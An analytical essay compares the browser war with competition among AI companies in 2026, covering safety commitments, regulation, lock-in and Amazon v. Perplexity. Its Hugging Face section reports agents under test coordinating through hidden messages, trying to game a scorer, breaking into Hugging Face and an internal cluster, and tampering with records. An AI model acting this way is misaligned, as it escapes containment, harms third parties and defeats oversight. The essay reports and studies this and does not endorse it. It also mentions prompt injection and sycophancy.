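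The reviewers also found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols (Here & Now, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The institute isn't neutral, since it called for a pause in AI development in 2023. The experts' grades also depend on judgement and on what companies choose to reveal. The index is useful evidence that commitments have weakened across the industry, but it can't show why.

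AI companies may look worse than the browser makers partly because they promised more. Netscape and Microsoft published no safety thresholds in the 1990s, so nobody could catch them breaking one. When Microsoft released Explorer 3 without a same-origin policy, it had no public document to rewrite and did not have to explain itself. Anthropic had to rewrite its published policy and explain the change, and anyone can compare the 2026 version with the 2023 version.

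The evidence about motive is better for the browser war in one respect. The antitrust case revealed private messages, such as James Allchin's about how Explorer was going to win, whereas much of what is known about AI companies' motives comes from statements they chose to publish. It is more comfortable for a company to say that its rivals forced it to weaken a promise than to admit that the promise had become expensive.

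### Do customers pay for safety?

Business customers may be an exception to the claim that buyers reward only what they can see. A large company can employ specialists, ask for test results and refuse to buy an agent that might leak its files. Anthropic looks like an encouraging example. It had the best safety grades in July 2026, and by September, according to Karpf, it was beating OpenAI commercially and had made a profit for two quarters in a row.

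This does not show that customers were paying for safety, since they may have chosen Claude for its coding ability. Mowshowitz describes adoption of Fable 5, which has strict safeguards, as relatively low, although its price or other factors could explain that.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible. His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He makes a more modest claim about customers, who he says "sometimes" have a similar effect.

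This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible. AI researchers can judge a developer's safety work far better than most buyers can, and they are scarce enough for companies to care what they think. Browser programmers might have had the same power in 1996, though there is little sign they used it.

Customers' influence on safety work probably depends on who would be harmed. A business that buys an agent has good reason to pay for protection against prompt injection, because it could lose its own files. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a stranger using the same model to design a weapon. Even people who are at risk may not notice, as with the users who liked the flattering version of GPT-4o when OpenAI tested it.

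## Does AI face more oversight than browsers did?

AI developers face far more oversight than Netscape and Microsoft did. No official could block the release of a browser because it was insecure, whereas in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two AI models. But most of the new rules concern catastrophes or disclosure, and few would stop a company from releasing an agent that leaks its users' email.

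### What constrained browser makers

Nobody had authority over browser security in the 1990s. The Internet Engineering Task Force could publish standards but couldn't make anyone follow them, and both Netscape and Microsoft ignored RFC 2109's default for third-party cookies. Most of the people who found security holes were students, academics and hobbyists, who chose what to examine. The CERT Coordination Center could publish a warning and suggest turning a feature off. This arrangement worked well enough for plain mistakes, such as Netscape's guessable encryption keys, but not for designs that a company wanted to keep.

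Users could not expect much help from the courts either. Browser licences typically supplied the software "as is", with no promise that it was secure and little or no liability for damage. The antitrust case was about monopoly, and security came up only as a side effect of building the browser into Windows. After the browser war had ended, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did apply consumer protection law to security promises. In 2002 it settled charges that Microsoft had exaggerated the security of Passport, its online sign-in service.

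The US government did control one security feature directly, but its export rules on encryption made browsers weaker.

### The new laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must:

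- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it
- summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model
- report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it
- regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

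Each company writes its own framework, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. New York requires the same frameworks and model reports as California and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A new state office can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reports. Large developers must also file a statement before they develop or deploy a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The statement covers ownership and contact details,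 so it is closer to registration than to a safety check.

Illinois requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither of the other states does this. Audits would partly address the complaint that AI companies judge their own compliance, though Anderson's work on security testing suggests that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois law includes rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

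The EU AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it against attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

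| Rule | Who must comply | Main requirements | Penalty | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | None on safety grounds, but a statement must come first |
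| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Safety disclosures, incident reports, yearly audits from 2028 | State enforcement, with no private lawsuits | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models offered in the EU | Documentation for all, testing and risk reduction for the most powerful | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No approval beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
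| UK AI Security Institute | Developers that agree to take part | Access for government testers | None | None |

### A voluntary system that can stop a release

The US federal government has done more to delay releases than any of these laws, with less legal basis. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. According to Just Security, the order creates no compulsory licence and cites no law that would permit one. Just Security expected courts to block a compulsory licence imposed without such a law.

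Export controls, which had weakened browser encryption in the 1990s, became the government's most forceful tool for holding back AI. On 12 June the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (Stratfor, 2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted.

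The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but has not published it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, an article in the legal journal Lawfare, calls the framework a licensing system in practice and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls it voluntary "in name only".

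### Which rule would have caught an insecure agent?

Even if SB 53 had been in force, it would probably not have applied to the flaw in Perplexity's Comet that let an attacker use a Reddit comment to steal a user's login code. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model is not a frontier developer under the law. Stolen accounts, even in large numbers, are also unlikely to amount to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

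The second reason also applies to the flaws in Muse, although Meta has more than enough revenue to count as a large developer. A web page that exposes a user's private chats is a serious failure for that user but falls well short of a catastrophe. New York uses the same definition, so its law has the same gap.

Federal testing is unlikely to help much either. The June order dealt with the cybersecurity risks that advanced models pose, so officials probably test mainly whether a model can break into computers. The framework may also cover browser-style flaws, which let other people take control of the model, but it is unpublished, so outsiders can't check.

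Consumer protection law is broader, because it applies to any business and doesn't require a catastrophe. According to CBS News, the FTC confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and it reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Eight states sued OpenAI that month, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and Florida had sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press.

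Deception is easiest to prove against a company that promised too much. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit that prompt injection can still defeat their agents' protections. These admissions are useful to customers, but they make deception harder to prove, even if the agents are no safer. The FTC could still call a release unfair if it caused substantial harm that users could not reasonably avoid and that the release's benefits did not outweigh.

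The European law that comes closest to requiring AI products to be secure before release is the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software products in general, including browsers. From December 2027, it is due to prohibit companies from selling them with known exploitable vulnerabilities. AI agents have a known weakness to prompt injection, which no developer has removed completely. If regulators counted this weakness as a vulnerability under the Act, they would have to decide how much resistance is enough.

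### The Hugging Face break-in

The worst publicly known failure of AI agents in 2026 happened before the main model involved had reached any customer. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the attack developed:

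1. On 8 July OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without internet access, but they could all fetch software from a shared server called Artifactory.
2. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck started leaving messages for each other in the names of folders on the shared server. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.
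3. Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read about the test online and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.
4. The agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. One found Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, and others used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get into the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack.

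OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found its flag, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it took as permission.

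The two accounts differ slightly on motive. OpenAI emphasises agents trying to look up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, think most agents were trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents' written reasoning supports this second view well, although the investigators had to rely on sometimes unreliable AI systems to read most of it.

OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it, unintentionally wiping the message board, and resumed testing. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the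 alert that led OpenAI to discover its own agents were responsible. By then, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards that protect its customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It also wasn't running its programs for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it had improved them using what it learned from this attack, so they might do less well against an unfamiliar one. Nobody independent has checked the company's claim, because the outside investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or response, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary.

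The damage was limited. Agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

### Rules about release and harm before it

OpenAI never meant to release the internal model that led the attack, so a rule that gives officials 30 days with a model before its release would not have applied to it. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model goes on the market, and this exemption probably covers a model that was never meant to be marketed.

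SB 53 does better because it addresses internal use. It requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages the risk that a model will get around oversight inside the company. Yet the break-in might not have counted as an incident that OpenAI had to report. It killed and injured nobody, and no one has put the damage anywhere near $1 billion. It could still count if a model deceived its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either side of that question. Agents did tamper with some of their records, and the test was designed to have them hack other software, not deceive their developer. But according to Greenblatt, they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

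The 15-day deadline also starts only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that fails to notice one doesn't have to report it. In this case, OpenAI told the public within two days of finding its agents' activity, faster than California or New York would have required.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The claims that Xinhua describes rely on much older kinds of law, against unfair competition and public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI,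 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents, the total would be at least $265,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could also count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants any profits from the practices and an order to stop them. Such an order could change how OpenAI tests its models, a risk no browser maker faced.

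The break-in does not fit the comparison with browsers well. A browser did harm when an outsider attacked it, and a copy running in Netscape's offices before release endangered nobody else. OpenAI's agents chose their target themselves, during an evaluation meant to show which safeguards the models would need. Testing a capable agent is itself dangerous unless the developer can contain it, so a company that ships too early needs containment as well as more testing before release.

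Some of the browser engineers' lessons still apply. The agents escaped through ordinary vulnerabilities in a shared server, much as an applet might have escaped through a flaw in Java. Like Chrome's sandbox, the research systems that OpenAI says it is building should contain a single breach, keeping it from reaching the internet or other internal networks. The agent that took "GO" for permission made much the same mistake as an agent that obeys a comment planted on a web page.

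### Too weak or too heavy?

Critics who find oversight too weak can point out that much of it depends on the companies. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order created the framework for a workable system but failed to make it compulsory. California's legislators softened SB 53 before passing it. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and kept assessments of internal models from the public.

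The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log every case of serious misbehaviour by their agents and to investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers. METR's staff had access to OpenAI because the company invited them. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

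Opponents of heavier regulation worry that it will cause delays and give officials too much power. Stratfor, which analyses political risk for businesses, warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued that voluntary testing already gives the government time to respond to threats, and that any "regulatory choke point" will become a political tool for later administrations. The worry about power looks stronger after June, when officials took two models off the market without a published standard that Anthropic could have met.

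Safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. A rule that only required stricter filters would have made this worse, though giving verified defenders access could solve much of the problem.

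The federal system can stop an AI release, which no state law can do, but it has no public test for deciding when to. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it "opaque, almost vibes-based" in remarks to Politico that PYMNTS quotes, and blamed officials for failing to hire the experts they would need. Because the system is secretive, developers also can't be sure their rivals face the same limits. In June, the government acted against Anthropic two weeks before OpenAI confirmed limits on its own new models.

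## Do AI products lock in users and developers as browsers did?

A company whose customers can easily leave has a reason to fix an unsafe product even when no regulator makes it. Most people can still leave an AI product without much trouble. Businesses find it harder once they have built their work around one, and personal agents may soon make it harder for everyone else.

Explorer's hold on its users was not simple either. Anyone could install Netscape's browser beside it, but most people still ended up with Explorer.

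### How Windows protected Explorer

Windows was much harder to leave than any browser, because it had by far the most users and so attracted by far the most programs. The US District Court for the District of Columbia called this the "applications barrier to entry". Its findings of 1999 show how far behind the rivals were:

| System | Programs available | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | More than 70,000 | At least 95% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs |
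| Apple's Mac OS | More than 12,000 | Not a realistic alternative for most Windows users |
| IBM's OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 at its peak | 10% of the market at its peak |
| BeOS | About 1,000 | About 750,000 users, nearly all of whom also had Windows |

IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract programmers and copy parts of Windows. It gave up in 1996.

Navigator threatened this barrier because programs could run inside the browser on any operating system, so Microsoft used Windows to win the browser market. From July 1995, it included Internet Explorer with every version of Windows. Except for a few months in late 1997, PC makers could not buy Windows without it.

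Even Compaq, which sold more Windows PCs than any other company, could not resist pressure from Microsoft. In late 1995 or early 1996 it began removing the Explorer icon from the desktop of its Presario computers and adding an icon for an internet provider that supplied Navigator, the most popular browser among Compaq's customers. On 31 May 1996 Microsoft threatened to end Compaq's licence for Windows 95 unless the Explorer icon came back. Compaq's executives believed the company could not last long without Windows, and they restored the icon in June. Compaq later stopped installing Navigator on nearly all its PCs, and Microsoft guaranteed it a lower price for Windows than any other PC maker paid.

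Microsoft also stopped PC makers from changing what people saw when they first switched on a computer. Hewlett-Packard complained in March 1997 that this had increased calls to its support staff. A Hewlett-Packard manager added that the company would use another supplier if it had the choice.

None of this prevented a user from downloading Navigator, but the judge found that the average person, having chosen a browser, did not want the trouble of changing. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, economists at the consultancy Bates White, describe the burden of changing as minimal, such as losing bookmarks, in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (2026). The two views are compatible, because even a small inconvenience will keep people where they are if they see nothing to gain, and a safer browser looked much the same as an unsafe one.

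Companies had a stronger reason to stay with Explorer, because many had built internal websites, for jobs such as filing expenses or tracking stock, that relied on ActiveX or other behaviour found only in Explorer. An employee who used Firefox at home could therefore still need Explorer at work. When Microsoft retired Explorer 11 on most versions of Windows 10 in June 2022, it kept an "IE mode" in its newer browser, Edge, and promised to support it until at least 2029.

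### What the antitrust case changed

The government won *United States v. Microsoft*, but too late to help Netscape. In June 2000 the trial judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for Windows and one for everything else. A year later, an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law to protect its Windows monopoly, but it cancelled the break-up and rejected the finding that Microsoft had also tried to monopolise the browser market. It asked a lower court to reconsider whether bundling Explorer was itself illegal, and the Justice Department then dropped that claim.

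The two sides settled in November 2001. Microsoft had to let PC makers hide Explorer's icons and promote other browsers without punishment, and give rival programmers more technical information about Windows. The settlement did not require Microsoft to improve Explorer. By then Explorer had most of the market, and Microsoft was about to disband the team that built it.

### Do people switch between AI models?

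AI chatbots are easy to try because most companies offer a free account and the products work in much the same way, with the user typing a question into a box. People can also use several at once, which economists call multi-homing. Chan and colleagues think this makes one company less likely to take the whole market. Browsers all did roughly the same job, so there was little point in using two, but someone might prefer one AI model for programming and another for summarising documents.

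Estimates of how many people use more than one AI assistant vary widely. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, 82% of 170 active users had two or more assistants and 53% had at least three. Chan and colleagues cite a Fortune report on app data in which only one in five AI users had several apps. The survey was small and may have attracted enthusiasts, while app data can miss people who use a second chatbot through its website. The true figure for ordinary users is probably closer to one in five.

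Among the 45 Claude users in the survey, those who used more models tended to be less satisfied with Claude. Some may have been looking for a replacement.

The largest products are still gaining users. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. A month later, Alphabet said that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Weekly and monthly counts can't be compared directly, but Gemini's growth shows that ChatGPT's early lead did not stop people from adopting a rival.

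Software developers can switch even more easily, at least in principle. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three months of data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets a program use hundreds of models through one connection. Good new models found users within weeks. But they did not necessarily take them from rivals:

- When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while use of competing models showed no obvious change.
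- Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both grew quickly without an obvious fall in the use of other models.

Many customers also stayed with Claude when a cheaper model scored better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text), against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a coding test, Claude scored 60.4% without its extended reasoning, while Gemini scored 72.9%. Fradkin's possible explanations include qualities that the test did not measure, brand loyalty, and coding tools that worked better with Claude, but only some of these are lock-in.

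Fradkin also found that popular apps used a mixture of models, but this does not show that individual people switch, since each user could be loyal to a different model. OpenRouter data probably makes switching look more common than it is, because the service is designed to make switching easy and the data excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. A much larger study of OpenRouter, *State of AI* (2026), again found no dominant model. It also warned that switching becomes difficult once people have built their habits and working methods around the first model that solved their problem.

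Large businesses tend to add AI providers without dropping the ones they have. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of enterprises using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%. JPMorgan built a system for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside models, so the bank would not be "beholden to any one model provider".

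A low rate of switching can mean that customers are trapped or that they are content, so the 11% is weak evidence of lock-in on its own. The threat of leaving also matters, and some customers do leave. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to save several million dollars, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Open weights make switching easier because several companies can offer the same model, or customers can run it themselves.

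### Memory, accounts and distribution

AI products are becoming harder to leave as they collect more information about their users. After a year of conversations, an assistant may have stored details of a user's job, family and taste in writing. The user can ask it to write these down and paste the result into a rival product, but this will lose a lot of detail. Switching personal agents also means repeating the setup, because the user has to connect the new agent to email, calendars and shops and decide what it may do in each.

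AI products most resemble Explorer in how they are distributed. Google has put Gemini into Android, Chrome, its search engine and its office software, and Microsoft has put its Copilot assistant into Windows and Office. Chan and colleagues doubt that these defaults can lock people in, since anyone can open a rival's website in a browser. Explorer's users were also free to choose Navigator, yet Explorer still won as the default. But people can now see for themselves when one chatbot answers better than another, so they have more reason to seek out a rival.

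The economics of AI also favour large companies in a way that the economics of browsers did not, because an AI company pays for computing power each time somebody uses its model, while another copy of a browser costs its maker almost nothing. Google designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and can fund Gemini from its search profits. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, partly from companies they compete with. Chan and colleagues therefore expect a few large providers to dominate, though they add that researchers can leave to start rivals, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

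Competition authorities have acted sooner this time. In September 2025 an American judge in a case about Google's search monopoly barred the company from making exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, but let it keep Chrome. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival AI assistants back onto WhatsApp while it investigates whether Meta broke competition law. Meta had first banned them and then offered access for a fee, which the Commission considered too high for competitors to afford. The order can last until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal. It called the order "regulatory overreach" that would let OpenAI and other large companies use a paid service for free (Kelvin Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Associated Press, 2026).

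The Commission published its full decision in October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* summarises it, including the Commission's rejection of Meta's argument that technical pressures justified keeping rivals out. The Commission acted before finishing its investigation because it feared that companies would have to leave the market. Microsoft's rivals had no such help in 1996, and the trial judge ruled more than three years after the threat to Compaq.

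### Software built around one model

Developers can come to depend on a model's quirks, much as website builders came to depend on Internet Explorer's. They write instructions for the model, check the results and adjust the wording until everything works, without being told which parts of the model's behaviour they can rely on.

Suppose an insurance company uses a model to read claims. Its program works only if each answer begins with the date of the accident, which the current model always puts first, although nobody asked it to. A different model might begin with a polite sentence, and the program would fail even if the new model read the claims more accurately.

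*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of AI markets, treats a business like this as dependent on one supplier even when many others exist. This applies most strongly to products that rely on a particular model's features or on extra training the customer has given it. According to the paper, more companies now put a layer of software between their products and the models, which may make switching models cheaper over time.

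Unlike browser makers, AI companies have not preserved old behaviour. A new version of Internet Explorer had to open the pages that worked in the last one. An AI company releases a new model that behaves differently and shuts down the old one some months or years later, so even customers who stay with one supplier regularly have to adapt their prompts. This probably reduces lock-in, because a customer with good tests for moving between Claude models can also use them to try Gemini. Because AI companies don't preserve old behaviour, they are also freer than browser makers were to remove an unsafe design.

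AI developers are not completely free to change how their models behave, because other businesses' products may depend on that behaviour. If a developer trains a model to ignore all instructions in the documents it reads, as a defence against prompt injection, it will break the products of some businesses that put legitimate instructions in their documents. The developer then has a commercial reason to weaken the defence or make it optional.

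### Agents that pass as Chrome

Comet, the browser from AI company Perplexity, identifies itself as Chrome, which keeps Amazon from recognising and blocking Comet's AI agent. Internet Explorer used almost exactly the same workaround when it identified itself as Mozilla to get the pages that websites sent to Netscape's browser.

Amazon's lawyer wrote in October 2025 that Perplexity had agreed the previous November to stop using AI agents in Amazon's shop until the two companies reached terms (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). In August 2025 Amazon found Perplexity's Comet agent there, asked Perplexity to identify it, and blocked it when Perplexity refused. According to the letter, Perplexity released a version that evaded the block within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a temporary ban in March 2026.

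The appeal turned on who was using Amazon's computers. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes how the system works:

1. A user asks Comet's assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. The browser on the user's computer fetches the page from Amazon.
3. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions for moving around the site, and the browser follows them.

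On 4 August the appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's assistant accessing Amazon. It reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so under the federal law against hacking the user had gained access. The judges added that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court left the ruling in place in September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. An agent that contacted a shop from its developer's servers might get a different result, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

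Amazon and Perplexity both have a reasonable case. Amazon pointed out that researchers had shown how attackers could take over Perplexity's Comet browser, and it wants to know when an agent is acting in a customer's account. But Amazon also earns money from sponsored products, which an agent can ignore. A former Mozilla engineer makes this point in Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, and adds that, like Comet, the Vivaldi and Brave browsers often identify themselves as Chrome because websites treat unfamiliar browsers badly. If websites could decide which tools people may use, a shop could admit only its own assistant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others told the court that giving websites this power would harm competition.

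Explorer's false name did little harm to security, but an agent's could do more. A shop that recognises an agent could ask the customer to confirm an unusual order, or hide reviews that contain planted instructions, but it can't do this if the agent looks like a person using Chrome. Websites may block agents that identify themselves, so developers have little reason to be honest unless websites agree to treat such agents fairly.

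### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some people become attached to one model's personality. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

Restoring GPT-4o after users protested looks like backward compatibility, but for users attached to an old model instead of for old websites. It also had a safety drawback, because OpenAI had already had to correct GPT-4o for flattering people, and some of those who missed it most may have missed that warmth. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and nobody else's product stopped working as a result. The protest delayed the change by about six months, whereas browser makers have kept some unsafe designs for decades.

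Users could not take GPT-4o to another company because OpenAI never released its weights. Someone attached to an open-weight model can keep running it, but their copy will still have any faults that the developer has since fixed.

### Would shared standards help?

The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, removes some of the work of switching. Without a standard, a business that wants to use three models with ten tools may need a separate connection for each pair, or 30 in all. With one, each model and each tool needs to support the standard only once, for a total of 13 implementations. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol within months, according to Chan and colleagues, whereas Netscape and Microsoft rarely agreed so quickly.

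However, the protocol covers only the connection. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the costs of running agents, notes that each company's product still has its own way of choosing models and signing users in. Stored memories are also costly to move. As the price of using a model falls, companies may rely more on these barriers to switching to keep customers.

The standard does not make models behave alike. Two models can receive the same list of tools and choose different ones. Browser makers solved a similar problem by agreeing on exactly how to repair a faulty page, but nobody can specify a language model's behaviour in that much detail. A standard for exporting memories and permissions would be more practical. It would need good security, because thieves would want a file containing everything an assistant has stored about its user.

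### A long race or a neglectful winner?

If customers can leave easily, no AI company can feel that it has won, and the race will last longer than the browser war's six years. Companies would remain under pressure both to release features early and to repair them. If customers can't leave, the winners may neglect their products as Microsoft neglected Explorer after 2001. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) formally models this second case, in which high switching costs leave customers unable to act on evidence of harm, so the supplier has less reason to prevent it. This effect is an assumption of the model, not a measured result.

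For consumers, a long race between rival products is the better prediction for now. People can try another product in a minute, and neither ChatGPT nor Gemini has driven the other out. Personal agents could change this within a few years, particularly if one comes installed on a phone and already has access to the phone owner's accounts.

Developers who use models through an intermediary such as OpenRouter are even less tied to one company. Those who have built a product around one model's special features are more locked in, though they get practice in switching because companies regularly retire old models.

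Neglect by the supplier is a greater danger for businesses that have connected an agent to their files, trained their staff to use it and approved its security. They resemble the companies whose internal websites required Internet Explorer. Those companies seldom had another browser that could run the same sites, but most large businesses now have other AI suppliers and can send them new work, even if they can't easily move existing work.

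A company could also compete for new customers while neglecting those it already has. Economists have long expected this where switching is difficult, because a company can spend heavily to attract customers and recover the money once they are stuck. AI companies would find it harder to neglect existing customers' safety, since they usually run the same models for old and new customers, and a defence added to win a new contract protects everyone using that model. The customers most at risk are those who stay on an old model or product after its developer has lost interest in it.
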